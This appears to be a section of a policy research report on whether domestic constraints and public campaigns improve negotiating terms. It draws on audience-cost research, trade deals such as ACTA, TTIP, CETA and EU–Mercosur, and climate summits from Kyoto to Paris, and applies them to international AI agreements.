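The case studies in *Double-Edged Diplomacy* (1993), edited by Peter Evans, Harold Jacobson and Putnam, were an early test of whether tied hands bring better terms. They range from British and American negotiations over oil and civil aviation in the 1940s to the Camp David talks between Egypt and Israel and trade disputes of the 1980s. In his concluding chapter, Evans found that leaders seldom tied their own hands on purpose and that the tactic seldom worked when they tried it. Leaders valued their freedom to manoeuvre and put more effort into loosening constraints at home. They sometimes helped a foreign counterpart do the same, much as Carter's advisers wanted to give Schmidt something to show his critics before the Bonn summit.

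This finding counts more against Schelling's account of what negotiators do than against his logic. A constraint that negotiators did not create, such as the American two-thirds rule for treaties, could still improve a country's terms. The cases are also hard to classify, since a leader who has stirred up opposition to a concession will say that the opposition was already there. Schelling doubted that an observer could usually tell whether a negotiator had used the tactic deliberately or by accident.

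### Audience costs

A public promise can bind a leader if breaking it does the leader political damage at home, which is known as an audience cost. Fearon's *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994) presents the best-known model of audience costs. In the model, two governments confront each other in a crisis, and each must choose at every moment whether to attack, back down or escalate. The longer the public confrontation lasts, the greater the audience cost of backing down.

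The domestic penalty for backing down from a public threat can work in two ways. Leaders who don't intend to fight will avoid making such threats, so making one is a sign of resolve. The threat may also create resolve, because backing down would now hurt the leader more than fighting. Fearon expected democracies to gain most, since their voters can remove a leader who bluffs. If both sides commit themselves publicly before learning how determined the other is, they can end up in a war that neither would have chosen at the start.

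Most of this research concerns threats of military force. A government that vows to reject any AI agreement that lacks inspections is threatening only to walk away, so the findings apply to it by analogy.

Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, tested for audience costs in an experiment. More than a thousand American adults read about a country that had invaded its neighbour. Some read that the president threatened to push the invaders out but then sent no troops. Others read that the president said from the start that the United States would stay out. The invasion succeeded in both versions. About half of those who read about the empty threat disapproved of the president's handling of the crisis, compared with about a third of the others, a difference of 16 percentage points. The difference was larger when the president had escalated further before backing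 down.

Later experiments have supported the basic result. In early 2023, researchers repeated the experiment with about 3,000 people in each of seven democracies, including Nigeria, India and Japan. The empty threat reduced support for the leader in all seven, though the average effect was about half as large as Tomz's. *Is There a Trump Effect?* reports an experiment run during the 2016 presidential transition, in which Republicans and Democrats punished Donald Trump equally for backing down.

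Researchers are less sure why people punish leaders who break their promises. If people simply dislike inconsistency, they should also punish a leader who promises to stay out of a conflict and then joins it. Levy and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, found that they do. But *Backing Out but Backing In Audience Costs?* (2022), which repeated that experiment with respondents surveyed in 2021, found a penalty only for leaders who promised to intervene and then stayed out. Some of the apparent penalty for breaking a promise may therefore be a penalty for looking weak.

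A fall in approval also does not show that a leader can no longer back down. In the numerical example, failed talks leave A's ratifier 3 away from the preferred result. Suppose signing anything below 3 carries a penalty of only 1. A deal at 1 is then 2 away, and the penalty brings the loss to 3, the same as having no deal. The ratifier will therefore accept anything from 1 upwards, despite the public promise to hold out for 3. With a penalty of 2, it will accept nothing below 2. B can make the same calculation and will believe the promise only as far as the penalty supports it.

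*The Political Costs of Crisis Bargaining* (Trager and Vavreck, 2011) argues that Tomz's experiment established that audience costs exist but left open whether a threat would be credible, because it did not compare these costs with the political damage of going to war. The paper's survey experiments measured presidential approval for every outcome of a crisis, including war.

### The historical objections

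Snyder and Borghard (2011), in *The Cost of Empty Threats*, searched crises since 1945 for leaders whose publics punished them for breaking a threat, and found hardly any. They concentrated on cases that should have been easy for the theory to explain, such as those with a clear ultimatum. In the Suez crisis of 1956, their clearest example of an ultimatum, the public did not punish the leader who backed down. The public did punish a leader in the Iran hostage crisis, but it is unclear whether voters objected to the broken threat or wanted a tougher policy anyway.

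Snyder and Borghard offer several explanations. Leaders mostly avoid threats that they cannot back away from, preferring phrases such as "grave consequences". Voters care more about whether a policy is sensible than whether it matches an earlier speech, and Snyder and Borghard found no case in which a public that opposed force punished a leader for failing to use it. A leader can also justify backing down by citing new information. The Reagan administration dropped a threat against Nicaragua after learning that the Soviet Union was not sending MiG fighters there. Finally, authoritarian opponents may not follow another country's domestic politics closely enough to notice that its leader cannot back down.

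When Britain and France confronted each other over Fashoda, on the Nile, in 1898, the British public and several ministers demanded a hard line, while the prime minister, Lord Salisbury, was inclined to be more flexible. Salisbury then published his uncompromising diplomatic letters, which appeared to lock him in. It is easy to mistake their publication for the cause of a constraint that already existed. Publishing them may have made that constraint more visible to the French.

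In 2012, the historian Marc Trachtenberg examined about a dozen crises between great powers and also found no evidence that audience costs had shaped their outcomes.

Defenders of the theory reply that if audience costs are high, sensible leaders will not make threats they might have to abandon, so historians will rarely find leaders being punished. Snyder and Borghard answer that leaders do sometimes fail to carry out threats, and that historians can study those cases. The defenders' argument has some force as an objection to simply counting punished leaders. It is a weaker objection to Trachtenberg and to the other half of Snyder and Borghard's work, which looked for signs that opponents had given way because they saw that a leader could not easily back down.

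Statistical work gives the theory more support. Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco (2018), in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace*, estimated audience costs from data on international disputes. They concluded that raising these costs in every country would make the world more peaceful, mainly because governments would avoid starting disputes with states committed to standing firm. They inferred this from a pattern across many disputes, so it can be true even if the mechanism is hard to find in any one crisis.

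*Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) notes that many findings are consistent with audience costs, but that there is less evidence that the costs are typically large enough to commit a leader. The paper's model suggests that a weak commitment can be worse than none. If the costs are too small to stop an irresolute government from bluffing, opponents sometimes challenge a threat that turns out to be real. Very large costs force even a government that would rather concede to fight.

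The main doubt about the tied-hands claim at AI summits is how large a penalty leaders would face at home for breaking a promise. A leader who has promised "meaningful safeguards" can present almost any declaration as a success, especially one that asks for action only "where appropriate". A pledge to refuse any text without inspections of AI laboratories would be easier to check and so harder to escape, but it would bind the leader only if enough voters or party members cared about it.

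### Protest where the state controls the streets

A government that doesn't face competitive elections needs another way to show that its hands are tied. Weiss (2013), in *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China*, argues that street protest can provide one. Nationalist demonstrations are dangerous for an authoritarian government because they may turn against it, and breaking them up is politically damaging because the police would appear to be defending foreigners. By allowing them, the government takes a risk it could have avoided, which makes its tough position more believable and gives the foreign government a reason to offer something before the unrest grows.

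Her main evidence comes from two crises with the United States. In May 1999, during NATO's war against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three Chinese citizens. The American government called it an accident. The Chinese authorities permitted large demonstrations, and crowds threw stones at the American embassy in Beijing. In April 2001, an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for eleven days. People were angry again, but this time the authorities prevented demonstrations.

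Weiss reads the first decision as a display of resolve and the second as a sign that China wanted to protect the relationship. A leadership that uses political capital to restrain its own nationalists shows that it values a settlement. ChinaFile's description of *Powerful Patriots*, the book in which she extended the argument to Chinese foreign policy from 1978 to 2012, calls such restraint a credible signal of reassurance that gives diplomats more flexibility.

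The two crises are a limited test, since they differed in more than the handling of protest. In 1999 American bombs had killed Chinese citizens inside their embassy, and the United States would probably have apologised without any demonstrations. In 2001 China was holding 24 Americans, which gave it leverage that did not depend on protests. Allowing a protest also works as a signal only if the government could have prevented it, since otherwise the decision reveals nothing about its intentions, and cannot end it at will, since otherwise there is no risk in allowing it. Foreign officials who saw the authorities providing buses for students in 1999 had reason to question how much danger the leadership was in.

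For the same reason, a lack of protests in such a country is poor evidence that the public is indifferent. There may be no protests because nobody wants to march or because the government is stopping them to keep its options open.

Chinese leaders can also lose public approval over what they say, even when nobody protests. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* (2019) reports two survey experiments that Weiss and Allan Dafoe ran in China. Respondents disapproved more of inaction when the government had first made an explicit threat to use force. But they approved of vague bluster, even when the government didn't act on it. A Chinese leader can therefore please people at home with tough language and still compromise abroad, as long as the leader never specifies what China will do.

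## What did public campaigns do to trade negotiations?

Trade agreements often need a recorded vote at home, and people have campaigned against them for decades, so the effects of public pressure are easier to trace in trade than at AI summits. The table compares six negotiations. It leaves out the other causes of each outcome, which sometimes explain most of the result.

| Negotiation | What campaigners demanded | Ratifier they reached | Outcome |
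|---|---|---|---|
| Multilateral Agreement on Investment, 1995–98 | Drop the draft | Parties in the French government | Governments gave up |
| World Trade Organization meeting in Seattle, 1999 | No new trade round, or one with labour and environmental rules | The American president | No new round until 2001 |
| Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement, 2012 | Reject it | European Parliament | Parliament voted it down |
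| EU–US trade talks, 2013–16 | Stop the talks | European Parliament and German governing parties | The EU changed its investment proposal, and the talks lapsed |
| EU–Canada agreement, 2016 | Do not sign | Parliament of Wallonia, in Belgium | Signature three days late, with clarifications |
| EU–Mercosur agreement, 2025–26 | Reject it, or protect farmers | Italian government and European Parliament | Signature with farm safeguards, and a court review |

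### Investment rules and the Seattle meeting

In May 1995, ministers of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, opened talks on rules for foreign investment. Canner's *The Multilateral Agreement on Investment* describes plans to protect investors, open more industries to them and settle their disputes, with a deadline of May 1997. Few people outside government paid attention until 1997, when campaigners put a leaked draft online. The draft would have let companies seek compensation from foreign governments through arbitration. Ethyl, an American chemicals firm, was already using a similar rule in the North American trade agreement to challenge a Canadian ban on importing a petrol additive. Canada settled in 1998 for $13 million. About 600 organisations signed a statement against the OECD draft.

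The campaign had the most effect in France. The prime minister, Lionel Jospin, governed with Communists and Greens, and French film-makers feared that the agreement would end the protection of their industry. Jospin withdrew France from the talks in October 1998, and they were over by the end of the year.

The campaign against the Multilateral Agreement on Investment probably ended negotiations that were already failing. Negotiators missed their 1997 deadline when the campaign had barely started. They extended it by a year, but in April 1998 a final text was still far off and they accepted a six-month pause, according to Rugman's *The Political Economy Of The Multilateral Agreement On Investment*. The United States and the EU were also quarrelling over American sanctions on firms that did business in Cuba, and governments had asked for so many exemptions that companies lost interest. Neumayer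 (1999), in *Multilateral agreement on investment*, gives civil society an important role alongside these internal disagreements, although he thinks its critique rested partly on misperceptions of what the agreement would do.

Seattle is the more famous case, but it is weaker evidence that public campaigns affected trade negotiations. In late November 1999, ministers from the 135 members of the World Trade Organization met there to launch a new round of global trade talks. At least 40,000 people protested. Some wanted no new round, while the American unions, which brought the largest contingent, wanted trade rules that protected workers. Protesters blocked the streets on 30 November, and the organisers cancelled the opening ceremony. The meeting ended on 3 December without a declaration.

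The blockade delayed the ministers by most of a day, but they had already arrived without an agreed draft. The EU and the United States disagreed sharply over farm subsidies, and developing countries resented the small private meetings in which the large economies tried to settle the text. African ministers announced that they would not join a consensus on those terms. Ministers failed to agree again in Cancún in 2003, with much smaller crowds outside. The split between rich and developing countries therefore explains the collapse better than the protests do.

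However, the protests may have widened that split. During the meeting, President Bill Clinton, whose party needed union support in the next year's election, told a Seattle newspaper that trade sanctions should eventually be used to enforce labour standards. Many developing countries saw this as protectionism. A demand popular with American voters thus made a deal harder for other governments to accept. Two years later, ministers launched a new round of trade talks in Doha, where Qatar let in few protesters.

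### The anti-counterfeiting agreement

The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) set stricter international standards against counterfeit goods and online piracy. The EU negotiated it with ten countries, including the United States and Japan. Opponents said it would delay trade in generic medicines and criminalize people who shared files. By early 2012, 22 EU governments had signed it, but it could not take effect in the EU without the European Parliament's consent.

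Crespy and Parks, in *The connection between parliamentary and extra-parliamentary opposition in the EU*, reconstruct what happened from documents and 18 interviews. Digital rights groups began working with Green members of the Parliament in early 2010. They first complained about secrecy, an issue members of all parties could agree on, and won a large majority for a resolution demanding access to the documents. They lost on the content of the agreement, which the Parliament supported in a resolution in November 2010. By late 2011 the campaigners were losing heart.

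Protests broke out in central and eastern Europe in early 2012, without direction from the groups in Brussels. Between 10,000 and 20,000 people marched in Warsaw. The Polish prime minister said that Poland would not ratify the agreement, six other governments in the region stopped their ratification procedures, and Germany decided to wait for the European Parliament's vote. Members of the Parliament who had ignored the campaign could now see that voters were angry and governments were divided. The Brussels groups went back to undecided members and helped to spread the protests west, to 120 cities on a single day in June.

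On 4 July 2012, the European Parliament rejected the agreement by 478 votes to 39, with 165 abstentions. It had received a petition with 2.8 million signatures from around the world (European Parliament, 2012). Many of those who abstained did not oppose the agreement but had wanted to delay the vote until the EU's top court ruled on whether it was lawful. Parliament had rejected that delay before the final vote.

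The Anti-Counterfeiting Trade Agreement (ACTA) failed even though business groups strongly supported it and its opponents had little money. Dür and Mateo (2014) argue that a few citizen groups brought the agreement to public attention, which drew in more groups, and that decision-makers turned against it as the opposition grew.

The Parliament also had its own reasons to reject the agreement. It had gained the power to block trade agreements only in 2009 and had never used it. Crespy and Parks consider this part of the explanation, because campaigners appealed to the Parliament's wish to be seen as defending citizens against a secretive Commission, the EU's executive. The same campaign might have ended differently in a legislature that didn't need to establish its reputation. Most of their interviewees were also opponents of the agreement or people who worked with them, and they may well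 overrate what the campaign achieved.

The rules of the vote also mattered, because the Parliament cannot amend an international agreement. It could amend a proposed law to open up the market in services, and in 2006, after two years of protest, it kept the law but amended it heavily to soften its effect on public services and social standards. The power to amend doesn't guarantee a compromise, however, and the Parliament twice rejected a law on port services that it could have rewritten.

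### The American and Canadian agreements

The EU and the United States began negotiating the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) in 2013. Tariffs between them were already low, so the talks dealt largely with differences in regulation. Big companies on both sides wanted a deal, but European campaigners feared it would weaken food and environmental standards. They objected above all to letting investors bring claims against governments before arbitrators, which had already caused serious trouble for the OECD agreement.

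Their petition to stop the talks gathered almost 3.3 million signatures in a year, although the Commission had refused to register it as an official citizens' initiative. An EU court overturned that refusal in 2017, after the talks had lapsed. In October 2015, a march in Berlin drew 150,000 people according to the police and 250,000 according to the organisers.

The campaign changed the European position. When the Commission consulted the public on investor claims in 2014, it received nearly 150,000 replies, about 97% of them through campaign websites with ready-made answers. In July 2015 the European Parliament voted 436 to 241 for a resolution asking for a different system. The Commission then proposed a permanent court with judges appointed by governments.

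It is much less clear whether the campaign ended the talks. After fifteen rounds, the two sides still disagreed about access to American public contracts and the protection of European food names, and American negotiators had shown little interest in the new court. Donald Trump's election in November 2016 ended any prospect of a quick deal. The negotiators never finished a text, so ratifiers on both sides had nothing to reject.

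Public opinion was less hostile than the marches suggested. EU surveys in 2015 found that more people supported the agreement than opposed it across the Union, but a majority opposed it in Germany, where the Social Democrats in the governing coalition were divided. Eliasson's *The Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership* found that opponents had some success in winning over the public, and that their activities correlated to some extent with opinion and with changes in the Commission's approach. The correlation with opinion could mean that the campaign changed people's minds, or that it grew because people were already worried.

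The clearest effect was on the EU's agreement with Canada. When the two sides finished negotiating it in 2014, it included provisions for investor claims, which they replaced with the new court in early 2016. Several governments also insisted that national parliaments approve the agreement, and the Commission gave way that July. More parliaments then had to ratify it, and in Belgium regional parliaments gained a say over whether the country could sign.

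On 14 October 2016, the parliament of Wallonia, a French-speaking region of Belgium with 3.6 million people, voted 46 to 16 against the EU-Canada trade agreement (CETA). The EU and Canada had to cancel a signing ceremony planned for 27 October. Wallonia dropped its opposition after Belgium promised to ask the EU court whether the agreement's court for investor disputes was lawful, and after the EU and Canada agreed on a legally binding joint statement on how to interpret the agreement. The statement confirms, for example, that governments may change their laws even if this reduces an investor's expected profits. Leaders signed the treaty on 30 October without changing its text.

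Party politics helps explain why the objection came from Wallonia. Its Socialist leaders were in opposition in Belgium's national parliament and were losing voters to a party further left. Still, their demands were specific enough for others to meet. The European Parliament approved the agreement in February 2017, most of it took effect provisionally that September, and the EU's top court ruled in 2019 that the investment court was compatible with EU law.

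### Mercosur

The EU negotiated with the South American bloc Mercosur for more than 25 years. European farmers fear cheap beef, poultry and sugar, and environmental groups expect more deforestation. In September 2025, the Commission presented the result as two texts. One is a broad partnership agreement, which all 27 member states must ratify. The other is an interim agreement with essentially the same trade rules. It needs only the European Parliament's consent and the votes of at least 15 governments representing 65% of the EU's population, so a regional parliament like Wallonia's cannot veto it.

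On 18 December 2025, farmers drove into Brussels during a summit of EU leaders. Police counted about 8,000 people and 1,000 tractors (Torbidoni, 2025). The Commission had hoped to sign the EU-Mercosur agreement that week, but postponed it because France and Italy wanted stronger protection for farmers (The Journal, *Farmers honk horns of 1,000 tractors in Brussels to protest trade deal*, 2025). The protest's effect is easy to overstate, because the European Parliament had already backed tighter safeguards two days earlier, by 431 votes to 161 (European Parliament, *Bilateral safeguard clause of the EU-Mercosur Partnership Agreement*, 2025). But farmers had protested before, and politicians knew they would be back.

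The Commission used the delay to win over doubters. It offered a crisis fund, faster payments to farmers, stricter checks on pesticide residues and lower duties on fertiliser, according to Reuters' *EU states back record South America trade deal after 25 years* (2026). Governments also adopted the Parliament's lower threshold for investigating a surge in imports, according to the Italian newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. On 9 January 2026, Italy switched from no to yes, and 21 governments approved the deal. Austria, France, Hungary, Ireland and Poland voted against, and Belgium abstained.

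Without Italy, the opponents no longer represented the 35% of the EU's population needed to block the agreement. French farmers had kept their government opposed to it, but France's vote did not decide the outcome.

Most of the concessions in this case came from the EU itself, whereas the tied-hands claim is that resistance at home will bring better terms from the other side. The European Parliament later adopted the safeguard regulation by 483 votes to 102. It requires the Commission to investigate when imports of a sensitive product rise by 5% on a three-year average and sell for at least 5% less than the domestic product. The Commission had proposed a 10% rise in imports, according to the European Parliament's *Mercosur*. Because the regulation is EU law, Europeans could tighten it without reopening the talks.

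The EU and Mercosur signed the agreement on 17 January 2026. Four days later, with thousands of farmers outside, the European Parliament voted to ask the EU court whether the agreement was lawful. The vote was 334 to 324, with 11 abstentions (European Parliament's *EU-Mercosur* (2026)). In its resolution, Parliament objected that splitting the deal bypasses national parliaments. It also objected to a clause that lets either side seek compensation for a measure that reduces its expected trade benefits, even if the measure breaks no rule in the agreement. The Mercosur countries could use this clause against new European environmental laws, according to the European Parliament's *Request for opinion from the Court of Justice* (2026).

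The referral worked against the deal's opponents. The Parliament cannot vote on consent until the court answers, which may take until early 2028, according to MercoPress' *EU-Mercosur deal, six months on* (2026). Meanwhile, the EU can apply the interim agreement provisionally, and has done so since 1 May 2026. Poland asked the court to suspend it, but the court's vice-president refused on 29 September. Poland had not shown that serious and irreparable damage was likely, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *The Vice-President of the Court of Justice dismisses Poland’s application* (2026). Poland's main case continues.

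Provisional application also changes the effect of a no vote. In 2028 the Parliament would be taking lower tariffs away from firms that had used them for well over a year, rather than turning down a promise of them, as it would have in 2026. Mercosur's exports to the EU rose by 27% in the first months of provisional application, according to the EU's trade commissioner. MercoPress' *Mercosur voices concern over EU restrictive trade measures* (2026) reported that the South American presidents still complained of restrictive European measures at their December summit, without naming any. The EU has kept out Brazilian meat since 3 September over the use of antimicrobials, though nothing ties that decision to the farmers' campaign.

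### Why pressure on trade mostly blocks

The usual explanation is that the losers from a trade agreement know who they are. The economist Mancur Olson argued in the 1960s that a small group with a lot at stake organises more easily than a large one whose members each stand to gain a little. The Mercosur agreement removes about €4 billion a year in duties on European exports. Shared among the EU's 450 million people, that is about €9 each, which most would never notice. A cattle farmer, by contrast, may lose much of their income.

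The public can also tolerate failed trade talks because trade continues without a deal. The EU and Mercosur traded goods worth €111 billion in 2024 without an agreement. Rejecting a deal leaves voters roughly where they were, but a politician who votes for one takes the blame for any farm that closes afterwards.

This account fits Mercosur well but fits ACTA and TTIP poorly. Groups with concentrated economic interests mostly supported ACTA and TTIP, and the opposition came from people worried about privacy, food or democracy, who had no income at stake. ACTA's opponents had an issue that had suddenly become prominent and a vote they could try to influence, and their supporters would lose nothing if there was no agreement. Concentrated losses make it easier to start a campaign, but a campaign can succeed without them.

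Public pressure changed the terms of a deal without defeating it when someone whose approval was needed was willing to accept it on certain conditions. Wallonia named its conditions, and Italy wanted protection for farmers. The ACTA protesters had no conditions for accepting the agreement, and the Parliament could not have amended the text to meet any. Most of the concessions to Wallonia and Italy were clarifications, court reviews and money for farmers, which did not change what had been agreed with the other side. A demand that the foreign government must meet, such as the labour standards sought at Seattle, is harder to satisfy.

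People remember these negotiations because there was a public fight over them. The EU was also negotiating with Japan, Singapore and Vietnam during the TTIP campaign, and hardly anyone marched against those agreements. The famous cases can show how public pressure works once it exists, but generalizing from them would overstate how often it decides the outcome.

### How far AI rules follow the same pattern

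Strict international limits on AI would also concentrate losses on a small group. A cap on the computing power used to train a model would hurt a handful of companies, which have committed enormous sums to data centres. Everyone else would share the benefit of a lower risk of serious harm, but nobody could identify a disaster that the cap had prevented. If Olson is right, the companies would organise against the cap more effectively than the public would organise for it.

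Campaigners for such limits also have a harder task than the trade protesters had. The protesters could stop ACTA by persuading one parliament to reject it. A binding AI treaty needs approval in every country that matters, so a company that opposes it has to persuade only one of the ratifiers who could block it.

The comparison between trade and AI talks is weakest on what happens if they fail. Without a trade deal, trade continues much as before, but AI systems keep improving while governments negotiate, so people who fear them see the outcome without an agreement getting worse over time. That should make them readier to accept an imperfect deal than European farmers were. People who expect their own country to win the AI race will draw the opposite conclusion.

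Not all firms lose from strict rules, either. A leading developer might welcome limits that also bind its rivals, much as European carmakers wanted the Mercosur deal that farmers opposed. Governments could buy off some of the other firms with longer deadlines or public contracts, just as farmers were offered concessions on fertiliser and farm payments, but each concession would make the rules weaker or more expensive.

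ACTA remains the best evidence that citizens with little money can beat organised business on a technical subject. It would be most relevant to a binding AI agreement that people thought too generous to companies, since the European Parliament could reject such an agreement as it rejected ACTA. The Parliament would have no such vote on a summit declaration. Crespy and Parks contrast ACTA with the 2011 protests against austerity, when crowds occupied squares in several European countries for months. Governments made most decisions on austerity among themselves, the European Parliament had little say, and the protests failed to change what the EU's institutions decided.

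## What did public campaigns do to climate summits?

Unlike the opponents of ACTA, people who march for a climate agreement need governments to accept a text, and often need legislatures to approve it. The US Senate has been the hardest legislature to win over since the 1990s, and much of the legal form of today's climate agreements comes from attempts to win its approval or avoid needing it.

### The Senate and the Kyoto Protocol

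Governments negotiate about the climate under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, a 1992 treaty whose members hold a conference, or COP, almost every year. The convention asked rich countries to aim to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. Sue Biniaz, for decades the US government's lead climate lawyer, recalls in the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw EP112 Transcript* (2026) that Republican senators accepted the convention because this target was not binding, and that the Senate approved it without a serious fight. The complaints came mostly from Democrats, who wanted more.

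In 1995 governments agreed to negotiate stronger commitments for rich countries but no new ones for developing countries. The U.S. Senate responded on 25 July 1997, less than five months before the Kyoto conference, by passing the Byrd–Hagel resolution (*S. Res. 98*, 1997) 95 to 0. It stated that the United States should not sign any agreement that would seriously harm the American economy, or that required rich countries to limit emissions without requiring developing countries to do so in the same period. The resolution had no legal force, but more than 60 senators from both parties had sponsored it, far more than the 34 needed to block a treaty.

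Little of the pressure behind this vote came from public protest. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Seizing the High Ground*, written by opponents of the Kyoto talks, says that business, labour and agriculture backed the resolution. The wider public seems not to have insisted on the senators' main condition. *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change* (Tingley and Tomz, 2013) cites a 2002 survey in which 82% of Americans with an opinion wanted their country to cut emissions whatever other countries did. Only 9% wanted cuts on condition that both industrial and developing countries made them too. However, the question did not mention costs, and few Americans chose their senators based on climate policy.

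Contrary to the tied-hands claim, this public constraint did not bring the United States better terms at Kyoto. Byrd (1998) told the Senate in *Global Climate Change* that senators, including John Kerry, had travelled with the American delegation to monitor the talks. Developing countries still kept their exemption. After Vice-President Al Gore intervened, the American negotiators accepted it, along with a binding target to cut American emissions to 7% below 1990 levels. Bill Clinton's administration signed the Kyoto Protocol in November 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001.

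The other governments went ahead, but only after a concession to Russia. The protocol needed ratification by countries that had produced 55% of the rich world's emissions in 1990, and without the United States they could not reach that share unless Russia joined. In May 2004 the EU agreed to support Russia's entry into the World Trade Organization, and Russia ratified the protocol that autumn. Binding targets did not keep every country in the protocol. Canada had ratified it after a vote in its House of Commons, but withdrew in 2011 when it was on course to miss its target by a wide margin.

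### Copenhagen

Barack Obama's administration came to the Copenhagen conference of December 2009 determined to avoid another agreement like the Kyoto Protocol, which the United States had signed but never ratified. The House of Representatives had passed a bill to cap emissions in June, by 219 votes to 212, but the Senate had not acted, so Biniaz had to help write an international target based on a bill that was not yet law. The negotiators took a figure from the House bill, consulted senators, and offered a cut "in the range of 17%", in line with "anticipated" legislation, which the Senate never passed.

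On 12 December a crowd marched through Copenhagen, 40,000 people according to the police and 100,000 according to the organisers. Six days later the leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa agreed on a short accord with no binding targets. Several other governments objected, so the conference only "took note" of it.

The marchers in Denmark had little chance of changing this result because the missing votes were in the US Senate, and the march gave senators no reason to fear losing their seats. China and India did not want binding limits on their emissions either. Opponents of a deal had an easier task because the Senate had already set conditions for one. Lieberman, in *Senate's Byrd-Hagel Resolution Should Guide Global Warming Discussion in Copenhagen*, pointed out that these conditions covered Kyoto "or thereafter", so Obama's negotiators had to consider them.

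The accord did introduce a method that proved useful, which was to let countries set their own targets without needing anyone's approval. The Carnegie Council's *Does the Legally Binding Character of the Paris Climate Change Agreement Matter* argues that far fewer countries would have made pledges if those pledges had been legally binding.

### How one word kept Paris out of the Senate

For the 2015 Paris conference, negotiators combined Copenhagen's self-chosen targets with some of Kyoto's legal force, an idea Biniaz credits to New Zealand. Under the Paris Agreement, every country must submit a new target every five years, explain it and report on its progress, but it has no legal duty to meet the target. American officials argued that the president could join on his own authority because the binding parts were consistent with agreements already approved at home. Obama's climate envoy, Todd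 Stern, had told senators in October that he wanted "something that is not binding" (King, 2015, *Paris climate deal unlikely to need Senate approval, says US envoy*).

Other governments knew that the US Congress limited what the United States could agree to in Paris. Months before the conference, Laurent Fabius, the French foreign minister who was to chair it, told African delegates that Congress would refuse any deal it had to vote on, "whether we like it or not". He said they needed a formula that suited everyone and that the United States could accept without going to Congress. *Foreign Relations Law As a Bargaining Tool?* (2021), which quotes his remarks, treats the Paris talks as a case of Putnam's two-level game.

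The formula nearly failed on the last day. In the final draft, released on 12 December, Article 4.4 stated that developed countries "shall continue taking the lead" by undertaking economy-wide targets to cut emissions, while developing countries "should" continue their efforts. Stern recalls in Exchange Monitor that he spotted the "shall". Lederman (2015) explains in *The constitutionally critical, last-minute correction to the Paris climate change accord* that "shall" would have created a legal obligation, and that the American delegation apparently believed this would require the approval of the Senate or of both houses of Congress.

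Kerry, who had been a Senate observer at Kyoto, was now secretary of state. He recalled thinking "We cannot do this and we will not do this" when he saw the word "shall". The French hosts reportedly warned him that other countries, particularly India, also wanted late changes and that reopening the text could destroy the deal. The conference secretariat then declared "shall" a typographical error, and governments adopted a version with "should" in both sentences. Some delegates from developing countries insisted that "shall" had been the agreed wording. A spokesperson for one group of developing countries said the EU had cited the US Congress when lobbying the group to accept the change.

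In a comment on Opinio Juris' *Is the Paris Agreement Historic?* (2015), the lawyer Daniel Bodansky saw little practical difference between the two words, except that Obama could now join without going to Congress, "which is, of course, huge".

It is disputed how much the Senate limited what the Americans could agree to. The legal scholar David Wirth argued that existing laws such as the Clean Air Act might have given the president enough authority to accept "shall". American courts usually avoid such questions, so Obama could perhaps have taken the risk. His negotiators also disliked the sentence because it bound rich countries and not poor ones, so the Senate gave them a good argument for something they already wanted. By contrast, the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that even the corrected agreement was a treaty and should go to the Senate.

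The same constraint had gained the United States nothing at Kyoto. By 2015 foreign governments had seen Washington sign a protocol and then stay out of it, so they had much less reason to think the threat to stay out was a bluff. They also needed the world's second-largest emitter in the agreement. *Foreign Relations Law As a Bargaining Tool?* suggests that the tactic works only when the threat is credible and other governments need the country in the agreement, which excludes most countries. India's government, for example, can join treaties without its parliament's approval, and the German parliament usually approves what the government has negotiated.

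### What the marches contributed

On 21 September 2014, two days before a UN climate meeting in New York, more than 300,000 people marched through the city, by the organisers' count. At the meeting, Obama told the other leaders that "our citizens keep marching". Six weeks later the Republicans won control of the Senate, which ended any remaining chance of getting the 67 votes needed there for a climate treaty.

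The main parts of Obama's offer also predated the march. His administration had proposed limits on power station emissions in June, and it had been talking to China since early in the year about the joint targets they announced in November. The march may have encouraged a president who was already looking for ways to act without Congress. Campaigners have a better example in Keystone XL, a planned oil pipeline from Canada that they had opposed for years. Obama refused it a permit in November 2015, about three weeks before the Paris conference, which he could do without a vote in Congress. He said approval would have undercut American leadership on climate.

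The French government banned marches in Paris itself after terrorists killed 130 people in the city on 13 November. Governments reached their most important climate agreement there with the streets largely closed to protesters, while the Copenhagen summit produced a weak agreement with tens of thousands of people protesting outside. Two conferences are limited evidence, but they don't suggest that the crowd at the venue decides the outcome.

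The text did include one demand popular with campaigners. Governments promised to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5°C, a goal that small island states had promoted for years. This was easier to accept than an emissions target because it didn't require action from any particular country.

### The school strikes and the yellow vests

A country that has chosen its own target still has to meet it with taxes, subsidies and regulations, and its public can oppose any of these. The French government planned to raise fuel taxes in January 2019, by about 6.5 cents a litre for diesel. On 17 November 2018, more than 280,000 people, many wearing the yellow safety vests that French drivers must carry, blocked roads across the country. Weeks of protest and rioting followed. On 5 December, while governments were meeting in Poland for that year's COP, France cancelled the increase. Its carbon tax stayed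 at €44.60 a tonne instead of rising to about €86 by 2022.

France did not leave the Paris Agreement or ask for different terms. The yellow vests did not need it to do either, because the fuel tax was in the national budget and ministers could remove it within days.

The school strikes pushed the other way. Greta Thunberg, a Swedish teenager, began hers alone in August 2018, and organisers counted more than six million people at the strikes and marches of September 2019. At the COP in Madrid that December, governments failed to agree on rules for trading emissions. The strikers had more influence through European party politics. Green parties gained seats in the European Parliament elections of May 2019. Ursula von der Leyen, who needed the Parliament's approval to lead the Commission, promised it a "European Green Deal" and won by nine votes, though the Greens voted against her. In Germany,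 the government announced a carbon price of €10 a tonne on the day of the largest strike. The Greens, who shared power in many states and could delay part of the package in the upper house, got the starting price raised to €25.

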